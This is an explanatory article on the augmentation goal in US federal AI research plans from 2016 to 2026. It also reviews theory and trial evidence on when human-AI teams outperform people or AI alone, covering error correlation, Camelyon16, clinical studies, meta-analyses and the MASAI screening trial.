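# AI techniques for augmenting human abilities: the 2016 US research direction and the evidence since

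## What the 2016 plan asked for and how later federal plans changed it

In AI research, human augmentation means using AI to help people notice more, remember more, decide better or move with more strength, rather than building a machine to do the whole task by itself. The United States government made augmentation a research goal in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan covers it in two paragraphs under the heading "Developing AI techniques for human augmentation", within the second of its seven strategies, on collaboration between people and AI.

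The White House uses the Council to coordinate science policy across federal agencies. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity chaired the interagency task force that drafted the plan. Other members came from NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency, the military research agency DARPA and other agencies. The task force's job was to set priorities for federally funded AI research, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to fund. Federal agencies had invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research and development in 2015.

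The plan set no budget or research agenda for any agency. Agencies kept their own missions and were to make sure that their combined work fitted the plan. The task force also left the effect of AI on jobs to a separate paper from the Council of Economic Advisers. The opening words of the plan's summary of Strategy 2, "Rather than replace humans, most AI systems will collaborate with humans", are therefore a forecast about technology, not a commitment to protect jobs.

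### Augmentation, replacement and complementarity

The task force used "augment", "complement" and "replace" without defining them. The terms need to be distinguished because evidence that AI does one is often not evidence that it does another.

A proofreader working alone finds 80 of the 100 spelling mistakes in a long document, and with a spelling checker she finds 90. This is augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it. If she lets the software correct the document and never reads it herself, that is replacement, in which AI does all or part of a task in place of a person. Complementarity is a harder standard than augmentation because the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. Testing for it requires the AI-alone baseline, which here is the number of mistakes the checker finds by itself, and the proofreader may not know that number. If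 the checker alone finds 85, she and the checker meet the standard with 90. If it finds 95, it has still helped her find ten more mistakes, but it would have found five more alone than they found together.

Let *H* be the person's score alone, *A* the AI's score alone and *T* the score of the human-AI team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a joint result. Augmentation means *T* > *H*, and complementarity means *T* > max(*H*, *A*). Any team that passes the second test also passes the first. When the AI is weaker than the person, max(*H*, *A*) is *H*, so the two tests are the same. They differ when the AI is stronger, because a team can then outscore the person without outscoring the AI.

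This may be why nobody worried much about the distinction in 2016. The task force noted that nearly all progress so far had been in "narrow" AI, built for one specialized task, and that most researchers thought general AI was decades away. A capable person still outperformed AI on most tasks, so help that improved the person's performance also produced better results than the machine alone.

### The augmentation passage

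The task force began its passage on augmentation by complaining that much earlier research had gone into "algorithms that match or outperform people performing narrow tasks". Elsewhere, the plan lists what that research had achieved: AI had passed human performance at chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. Every item compares a machine with a person. No such list existed for systems that "augment human capabilities across many domains", which the task force wanted more work on.

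It named four settings for this work:

- equipment that stays in one place, such as a computer;
- devices worn on the body, with smart glasses as the example;
- implants, including interfaces with the brain;
- rooms fitted out for a particular kind of user, for instance an operating room.

The plan then gives two examples. In the first, "augmented human awareness" lets a medical assistant point out a mistake in a procedure, using combined readings from several devices. The assistant could be either a person with better information or a piece of software; the wording allows both. Researchers have since built wearable devices that try to spot medical errors. The second example is a system that helps its user recall past experiences relevant to the current situation. Both examples depend on timing. According to a neighboring passage of the plan, a system should know what information to retrieve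 before the user asks for it, and should interrupt only when necessary and appropriate.

Physical augmentation appears in Strategy 1, on long-term research, rather than here. The robotics section there describes robots' promise to "complement, augment, enhance or emulate human physical capabilities or human intelligence". The sentence includes both helping a person's body and imitating it, with no preference between them, and the research needs listed after it (perception, reasoning, mobility, dexterous handling of objects, teamwork) are mostly abilities the robot needs.

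The augmentation passage gives no measure of success. It doesn't call for comparing a person using the AI with either the same person unaided or the AI working alone. A device could satisfy the wording by making its user somewhat better at a job that the software would do even better alone.

The second paragraph of the passage is about active learning, in which the algorithm selects examples for a human expert to label. In ordinary supervised learning, people label a large set of examples, perhaps thousands of photographs, and an algorithm learns from all of them. In active learning, the algorithm starts with a smaller labeled set and estimates its uncertainty about each unlabeled example. The expert labels only the uncertain ones, and the algorithm adds those labels to its training data and learns again. The expert therefore spends time on the examples whose labels improve the algorithm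 most.

The task force valued active learning for reducing the amount of training data needed, bringing in expert knowledge and raising trust in the resulting system. It wanted researchers to extend active learning beyond supervised learning, to methods that find patterns in unlabeled data and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It also wanted general ways to include expert knowledge in a learning algorithm, for instance as prior probabilities, which are estimates of how likely something is before seeing the data.

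The plan calls active learning "another type of collaboration", but here the person helps the machine. The expert who answers the algorithm's questions may not get any better at her own work, and once the algorithm has learned enough, it may no longer need her answers. Active learning can augment the expert's abilities if she later uses the improved system as a tool, but the system could equally be used to replace her.

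### Three roles, one of them replacement

In Strategy 2, the task force argued that fully autonomous systems suit places such as deep space or the ocean floor, but that many other jobs, such as disaster recovery and medical diagnostics, are "most effectively addressed by a combination of humans ...". The strategy rests on this claim of complementarity. The task force cited no study for it at that point, though a box in Strategy 1 describes a cancer-detection result in which an AI system and a pathologist did better together than either did alone. The plan then divides the work between person and machine in three ways.

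| Role of the AI | The plan's examples | In the terms above |
|---|---|---|
| Alongside the person | Support for working memory, retrieval from short- or long-term memory, prediction | Augmentation |
| When the person is under cognitive overload | Ground proximity warnings in aircraft, decision making, automated medical diagnosis | Augmentation, or replacement for as long as the AI decides |
| In lieu of the person | Complex mathematics, guidance of systems in contested military settings, control in toxic environments, very fast responses in nuclear reactor control rooms | Replacement |

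The plan calls the third role replacement and lists it under collaboration, so it never excluded replacement, although the summary's phrase "rather than replace humans" might suggest that it did. It did limit the role to tasks for which people have "very limited capabilities". A task that people do competently but an AI does better fits none of the three roles neatly, and this is the case in which augmentation and complementarity differ.

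The task force was more careful about how people use what an AI tells them. It warned that poor design could lead to excessive complexity, to overtrust or to undertrust. Overtrust is accepting AI output that is wrong; undertrust is rejecting output that is right. Either one can cancel the benefit of a good system, and a remedy for one can make the other worse, since a user who has learned to doubt a machine will doubt it when it is right too. The plan offers four design principles against these failures:

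1. Make interfaces, controls and displays intuitive.
2. Keep the operator informed of what the system is doing and when its state changes.
3. Keep the operator trained, including in how the system works and how it is likely to fail.
4. Make automation flexible, so that operators can decide whether to use it and can get more support when they are overworked or tired.

The principles come from a 1999 engineering psychology textbook by Christopher Wickens and Justin Hollands. They suit a person at a control panel supervising a machine whose failure modes a manual can list. The third principle is much harder to follow with a system that learns from data and fails in ways its makers did not foresee.

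The task force also complained that existing collaboration tools were mostly "point solutions", each tied to one environment, one platform and one goal, and it asked for more general methods. Its main example was Personalized Assistant that Learns, a DARPA program that built software able to learn a reusable procedure from a single demonstration. The US Army used the technology in a command system. Siri Inc. was founded in 2007 to commercialize it, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

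### The 2019 update: the same words, and the future of work

The first Trump administration kept the plan's seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry, in an update published in June 2019, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). Nearly 50 organizations and individuals had answered a public request for comments in 2018, and none asked to remove any of the strategies. The passage on augmentation barely changed. "Additional work is needed" became "more work is needed", but the four settings, the two examples, the three roles and the design principles all stayed. The update also repeated the task force's 2016 statement that researchers had so far used active learning only within supervised learning.

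The summary of Strategy 2 dropped the line about collaborating rather than replacing and instead set a research aim, to learn how to create AI systems that "effectively complement and augment human capabilities". A new opening section tied that aim to the future of work, which the 2016 task force had left to the economists. It described people and AI as partners across a range from shared control to full autonomy, which still allowed AI to act alone.

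The update also listed what agencies had started since 2016. NSF was funding research on work at what it called the human-technology frontier, aiming for broad participation in the workforce. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was pairing forecasters with AI systems to improve warnings of hurricanes, tornadoes and other severe weather. The forecasters oversee the system's predictions and direct the outcome, which some call "humans above the loop". This is the clearest case of augmentation on the list. The National Institutes of Health entry is language-processing research on a database of 96.3 million facts drawn from medical abstracts and citations, which could support either researchers or a system that works without them.

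These entries describe programs and their aims but give no results. The later *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the government's coordinating program for computing research, also sorted agencies' AI work by strategy. That made human-AI collaboration a standing category in federal reporting. The category is used to count activity, so a program can be listed under Strategy 2 even if no one has compared the same person with and without AI.

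### The 2023 update: from the person to the team

The Biden administration's revision, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), went further. It kept the title of Strategy 2 and the phrase "complement and augment" in its summary, but dropped the augmentation subsection, the four settings, and that strategy's discussion of active learning. The robotics passage in Strategy 1 still mentioned augmenting physical capabilities.

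Five lines of work on human-AI teaming replaced the earlier priorities. The first is a science of teaming, which must start by finding out how much of the large body of research on human teams applies when one member is a machine; the plan describes its relevance as "unclear". The second is better models and measures of team performance. The third is trust. The fourth is learning from failures, using recorders that log what went wrong and testbeds that imitate real working conditions. The fifth is new forms of interaction, including ways to determine when a person and a machine should hand control to each other.

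The 2023 update quoted the three roles from the 2016 plan and called for moving beyond them. It argued that the older scheme treated people as operators, and it called for machines to be teammates that adapt to the state of the person they work with, anticipate that person's abilities and intentions, and apply what they learn to new situations. It described each of these as an unsolved research problem.

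The goal shifted from improving the person in 2016 to improving the human-AI team's result in 2023. This is a change of substance, because a team's score can rise when its human member becomes more capable, but also when the machine does more of the work and the person less. The 2023 plan came close to the question of complementarity when it called it a "grand multidisciplinary challenge" to ensure that a team's collective abilities are "significantly better", but it did not specify better than what. It did ask for models that could predict the value of different team compositions, and its list of arrangements to compare includes decisions made by AI alone, so the research it described could include an AI-alone baseline.

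The 2023 plan is blunter about human oversight than the earlier versions. It says early research had found that a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews or approves what the AI does, is "not a universally effective method for catching errors". It adds that such a reviewer may make a system look more robust or fairer than it is. The passage cites no particular study, but it casts doubt on an assumption that is easy to read into the 2016 plan, that a well-informed and well-trained operator will notice when the machine is wrong. The 2023 plan calls for controlled experiments with the people who would use these systems, and for research that tracks effects on job satisfaction and skill retention as well as performance. Poor skill retention, which others call deskilling, is the loss of a person's unaided ability after regular use of AI. Neither earlier version listed it among the research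 needs of Strategy 2.

### The rewrite that began in 2025

In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, the federal coordination office for computing research published a notice in the Federal Register asking how to rewrite the 2023 plan to secure American dominance in AI over the next three to five years. Comments were due by May 29, and the office received 350. Augmentation was still among the possible priorities, but the reason for funding it was now national advantage. The notice's examples included human-AI interaction, as one kind of high-risk research relevant to competitiveness, and AI systems and education that support American workers and raise their productivity.

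The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's copy), issued in July 2025, recommended steps for federal agencies. One was to publish a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The new strategic plan was to prioritize new paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI, as well as advances in interpretability (understanding why a model produces what it does), control and robustness. None of these priorities is about how people and AI work together, although interpretability could help users judge when to trust a system.

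The Action Plan's section on workers declares a "worker-first AI agenda". It calls for training in AI skills, tax-free reimbursement for that training, a research hub to track AI's effect on the labor market, and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. These measures deal with AI replacing workers as much as they encourage complementary use, and they include no program to design tools around what workers can already do. A recommendation in another section is closer to the 2016 aim. It asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture that would, among other things, measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". Those measurements could show augmentation, but showing complementarity would also require testing the AI by itself.

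In August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan. This refers to a separate national security plan for AI, so it doesn't show whether the new R&D plan exists yet. The article was about the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each new national security strategy and which deals with military capability and homeland defense. OSTP and the National Security Council are to prepare more detailed strategies for the technologies on its critical list, including AI.

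The security strategy gives some indication of where augmentation now stands in federal priorities. According to The Next Web, it names twelve subfields of AI and autonomy, including foundation models, swarm intelligence, autonomous command and control, and interpretability. Human-AI collaboration is not on the list, though the strategy describes the subfields as examples, not a complete list. The strategy does include brain-computer interfaces, one of the 2016 plan's examples, as a critical technology under future computing.

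No new version of the R&D plan seems to have been published by early December 2026. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27 and counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public information. The audit does not single out the R&D plan. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 update is the most recent full statement of what the federal government wants from research on people working with AI, though the current administration has said it wants the update rewritten.

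## Theory: when a person and an AI together outperform either alone

The 2016 plan relied on people and AI doing better together than apart but did not explain when to expect it. Later theory starts from a precise definition. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a set of answers falls from the truth. Lower is better. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when

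*L*(team) < min(*L*(person), *L*(AI)).

This is the earlier test, *T* > max(*H*, *A*), written for errors instead of scores. Augmentation, the weaker condition, requires only *L*(team) < *L*(person). Suppose a clerk's forecasts have a loss of 10 and an AI's have a loss of 4. If the clerk copies every forecast from the AI, her loss falls from 10 to 4, which counts as a large augmentation even though she contributed nothing. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies met the weaker standard mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. That leaves open why a person should take part, unless law or ethics requires it.

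Ferrario and colleagues also criticize the measure. It can be computed only once the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI or her own judgment about a current patient. A person and an AI that both perform poorly can meet the standard by doing slightly better together. The measure also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes, and results can improve on average while getting worse for some group of patients.

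### How error correlation limits the gain

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate how many days a repair will take. Both are unbiased, so their errors average zero. The spread (standard deviation) of the errors is 2 days for the AI and 3 days for the person. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how much they tend to err in the same direction on the same repairs. A ρ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

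A manager combines the estimates by giving the person's a fixed weight *w* and the AI's the rest, 1 − *w*. Writing *h* for the person's spread and *a* for the AI's, the square of the combined spread is

*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*ah*.

The weight that makes this smallest is

*w* = (*a*² − ρ*ah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2ρ*ah*).

The denominator is positive, so the person's estimate should get positive weight only if the numerator is also positive, which requires ρ < *a*/*h*. In general, combining helps only if the error correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger. In this example, that threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67.

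| AI's spread | Person's spread | Error correlation | Best weight on the person | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

Above the threshold, the formula gives the person's estimate a negative weight, which would move the answer away from it. The example doesn't allow negative weights, so the manager does best to use the AI's estimate alone.

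The last two rows show that a stronger AI leaves the person less to add. Once the AI's spread falls to 1, the threshold drops to 0.33, and even when the errors are completely unrelated, adding the person reduces the spread only from 1 to 0.95. The improvement over the person alone is still larger than before, because the spread falls from 3 to 0.95 instead of 1.66. The example exaggerates the problem by using the same weights for every repair. A person who can tell which repairs the AI will misjudge could contribute more.

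Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found the same ratio in a model of classification, where the answer is a label rather than a number. Raising the correlation between person and machine lowers their combined accuracy only while the correlation is below the weaker party's ability divided by the stronger's. They also had people and neural networks label the same deliberately blurred or noisy photographs, and estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network were therefore a more useful pair than two people or two networks, if the network was not much worse than the person.

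Unlike those networks, which learned from images, large language models learn from what people write, so their errors may be more like people's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

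This matters more when nobody knows how good the AI is at the task, which the repair example assumed was known. Byun and Wilder studied a forecaster who knows only the minimum strength of the relationship between the AI's signal and the truth. If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the forecaster is guaranteed to improve by putting a small weight on the AI's signal. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a better AI or a worse forecaster, in proportion to the correlation. Even augmentation, which only requires improving on the forecaster alone, then becomes hard to guarantee.

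### The Camelyon16 cancer-detection result

The 2016 plan's example of complementarity came from Camelyon16, a competition in which programs searched images of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. The plan gave error rates of 7.5% for the AI, 3.5% for a pathologist and 0.5% for the two combined.

The error rates come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), by Wang, Khosla and colleagues, who built the winning system. The paper reports AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The system scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. The "error rate" is 1 minus AUC, so the system's 7.5% is the share of cancer-and-healthy pairs it ranked the wrong way round, not the share of patients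 it would misdiagnose. The 130 test slides, 50 with cancer and 80 without, make 4,000 such pairs. The system misranked about 300, the pathologist about 134 and the combination about 21.

The comparison included only one pathologist. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* describes the competition's five-step rating scale, from definitely normal to definitely tumor, which made it possible to rank slides. Wang and colleagues write only that the two sets of predictions "were combined". They do not give the rule for combining them or say whether they chose it before seeing the results.

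They attribute the gain to errors that were "not strongly correlated". The competition's other task, marking each individual tumor, suggests how the errors differed. The pathologist never marked healthy tissue as a tumor but did miss tumors. The system raised false alarms, but when allowed more than two per slide, it found a larger share of the tumors than the pathologist did. Combining the system's score with the pathologist's rating could therefore raise the ranking of a slide that the pathologist had rated too low, or lower the ranking of one on which the system had mistaken harmless tissue for cancer.

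The gain is suspiciously large. If both sets of scores followed bell curves and their errors were independent, the best combination of 0.925 and 0.966 would reach about 0.990, but the reported figure is 0.995. With 130 slides, the difference could easily be chance, but fitting the combination rule to the test slides would also raise the score.

The result also doesn't show how well a pathologist would do with the tool, because the pathologist read the slides independently and a formula merged the two verdicts afterward. Someone using the system at work would see its score and have to decide whether to believe it, and so could overtrust or undertrust it in a way the formula could not.

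The AI in the original result was weaker than the pathologist, but later systems soon did better. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (Lee and Paeng, 2018) lists systems with AUCs of 0.967 to 0.994 on the same test slides, all above the 0.966 scored by the pathologist, who had no time limit. The best of them, also from Harvard and MIT, nearly matched the 2016 combination without a pathologist's help. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, a pathologist could add at most 0.006 to that system's score.

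### Yes-or-no answers and double counting

Many decisions require choosing between answers rather than averaging two numbers. For example, a doctor and an AI may each answer yes or no with some degree of confidence, and a rule then picks the team's answer. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyzed such rules, from following the more confident party to using software that learns when to defer. They wanted to explain why human-AI teams in a large meta-analysis usually failed to beat their better member.

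They give a threshold for the correlation between the two parties' errors. Some rule for combining their judgments can outperform the more accurate party if and only if the correlation is below that threshold. When errors are strongly correlated, the two parties disagree mostly on cases where neither has much evidence, so their confidence doesn't indicate who is right. In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, the pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while the rest gained 0.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

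The proof assumes that each party's evidence follows a bell curve. It covers only rules that use the two answers and confidence levels, so its limit doesn't apply when the parties discuss the question and reach an answer that neither gave at first.

The exact value of the correlation threshold is doubtful. Guo and colleagues say it roughly equals accuracy when both parties are equally accurate and little better than chance. They then apply this approximation to parties who are 80% accurate and get a threshold of 0.8, but their printed formula gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Their result also conflicts with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally able parties gain at any correlation below 1. The general pattern that correlated errors shrink the gain is better supported than any particular threshold.

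All of these results assume that someone combines the two sources well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines them poorly because she treats the AI's recommendation as independent confirmation, when it is based partly on the same evidence as her own judgment. For example, a physician who finds a scan worrying may count it twice if the AI also suspects cancer from that scan.

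The overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When it is above one half, a weak AI makes the person's performance worse, because the harm from counting shared information twice outweighs the benefit of the little new information the AI adds. As the AI improves, it passes a first threshold, above which the person does better with it than without it, and later a second, above which the AI alone does better than the person with its help. Complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone, exists only between these thresholds.

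The model's formulas give the following ranges when the person's precision and the precision of the information available to everyone beforehand are both 1. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the spread, so higher is better.

| Overlap | AI precision at which the team is best | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Anything up to 1.55 | AI alone is best above it |
| 0.67 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Person alone is best below it, AI alone above it |
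| 0.85 | None | Person alone is best until the AI's precision passes 1, then AI alone |

At an overlap of 0.67 the range is narrow, and an AI about 10% more precise than the person already performs better alone than the two do together. This result depends heavily on the double counting. In the same model, a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how the two sources overlap always gains from the AI and always adds something to it. The second threshold therefore comes from a human mistake, which training or a display that separates new evidence from old might reduce. Amin and colleagues also assume bell-curve signals and squared errors, and they have not yet measured overlap in any real occupation.

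### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count how disagreements between the person and the AI end, without making assumptions about how people think. If the team never overturns an answer on which the two agree, it outperforms both exactly when the person and the AI are each right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the final decision sides with them.

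They checked this against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last column below shows the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own diagnosis when the AI's was different.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Stuck to own answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
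| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

The AI augmented the clinicians in all seven studies, but the team outperformed the AI alone in only three. In those three, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays. Where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the team did worse than the AI alone, as the repair example suggests.

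Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their counts suggest the opposite problem, undertrust. Across the four failures, clinicians who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 86% of the time, but those who were wrong accepted right advice only 34% of the time. Clinicians would have done better by following the AI.

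All four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one, so the type of system could explain part of the difference. The clinicians also answered twice, so some of their improvement may come from a second look.

### An inventory-control experiment

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied the definition to a job with many linked decisions. In three classroom games, 69 participants managed stock for three products, using real sales histories from the clothing chain H&M. In each period they chose how much to order without knowing future demand, and in one game some orders never arrived. Their score was their profit as a share of the maximum profit, which required meeting all demand with no stock left over.

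Each participant was to play once in each of three modes, assigned at random:

- The person saw a recommendation from a standard ordering algorithm and decided.
- The person also saw a recommendation from a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning, and decided.
- The language model decided, and the person could give it written guidance every four periods.

The second mode, the human-AI team, scored 0.534. The first mode scored 0.466, and the language model working from the algorithm's recommendation with no person involved scored 0.482. The better of those two baselines for each product averaged 0.484, so the team beat it by about 10%, far more than chance would explain. People added value when they made the decisions, but not when they advised the model from a distance in the third mode, which scored only 0.464.

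This meets the formal definition of complementarity, but the "human-only" baseline already included an algorithm's advice. The experiment therefore measures what a language model adds to a person with conventional software, and it has no baseline for a person with no help.

An average can also mislead, because a group using the AI can outscore both the AI and the same people working alone even if no individual does better than the better of the two. Suppose that two people score 0.4 and 0.6 alone and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker one copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they average 0.55, which beats the AI's score and their own average of 0.5, but neither has gained over the better of their own score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues tested for individual gains by comparing the whole spread of scores in the two modes. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending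 on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. The average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three products.

Part of the gain came from participants correcting for lost orders. The algorithm kept counting these orders as stock in transit, so it ordered too little. The language model sometimes noticed the problem, but when it followed the algorithm instead, participants raised the order themselves. They would have had less to correct if the model had caught every lost order.

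## Trials and records of use: AI in mental work

The theory predicts that AI usually helps the person who uses it, and that the two together seldom beat a strong AI working alone. The broadest test is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

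Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. On average, the experiments found augmentation, with people using AI outscoring people without it by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But they did not find complementarity on average, because the combination scored 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI working alone.

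When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Results also varied by task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost by 0.27. In creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, it gained 0.19, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

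Two experiments with the same design show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

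The method probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, because it compares the combination with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher score tends to be partly luck. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older systems, such as image classifiers. The same researchers have since repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published results in *AutoAnalysis* in October. AI agents carry out this review and update it as new papers appear.

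| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets of papers barely overlap, so this is close to an independent replication. The margins of error around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the difference doesn't show that complementarity has become rarer. Removing experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

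Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI performed alone. The other 397 can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to what the AI could do without them. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits to people, which can happen when researchers publish only their successes.

The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to judge the idea. In the 2026 data, dividing the task this way was associated with better results on both standards. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over the person alone in the 2026 data. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for new experiments, since the studies differ in many ways at once and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

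Using AI to conduct the review risks introducing errors. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an Anthropic model rechecked samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals for abstracts and 83% for full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. A more important limit is that the review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which often describe models that newer ones have already replaced. Its estimates also don't cover learning or the retention of skills.

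### MASAI: breast screening in Sweden

A pooled average is a poor guide to any particular job. One of the largest trials of AI in medicine, MASAI, tested it in Sweden's breast screening program, where two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The AI therefore augmented the radiologists' work but also replaced some second readings.

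The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). AI-supported screening was "noninferior", meaning that it was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance.

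According to ecancer, AI caused the 12% reduction, but the evidence for that is weak. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly four out of ten such trials.

There is better evidence that AI helped find cancers at screening. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier analyses of the trial, in which AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%. Epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of all cancers caught at screening, was 73.8% under standard screening. Combining that figure with the interval rates and the 29% gain gives a sensitivity of about 80% with AI. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

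By the same arithmetic, AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some of the women, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires longer follow-up that tracks deaths from breast cancer.

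MASAI is strong evidence about replacing one way of running a screening program with another. It cannot show whether the AI's marks help an individual radiologist read better, because the trial introduced the marks and the sorting together. It also had no AI-alone baseline. epocrates calls the method "AI-enabled single reading", but some mammograms still had a second reader, so the trial does not show that one radiologist with AI is enough for all of them.

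### Diagnosis with and without a person

A chatbot is harder to use well than the single-task AI that radiologists used in MASAI, because its answers depend on what the user tells it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with members of the British public. Participants read a description of a medical problem, then named conditions that might explain it and chose where to seek care. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

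The models usually named a relevant condition when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so much less often, and no more often than the control group, so the trial found neither augmentation nor complementarity. In the conversations, people left out important details, and they often omitted a correct condition from their answer even when a model had mentioned it, which may explain the result. However, the participants were acting out written cases, and sick people might describe their own symptoms better. The trial also used models from 2024.

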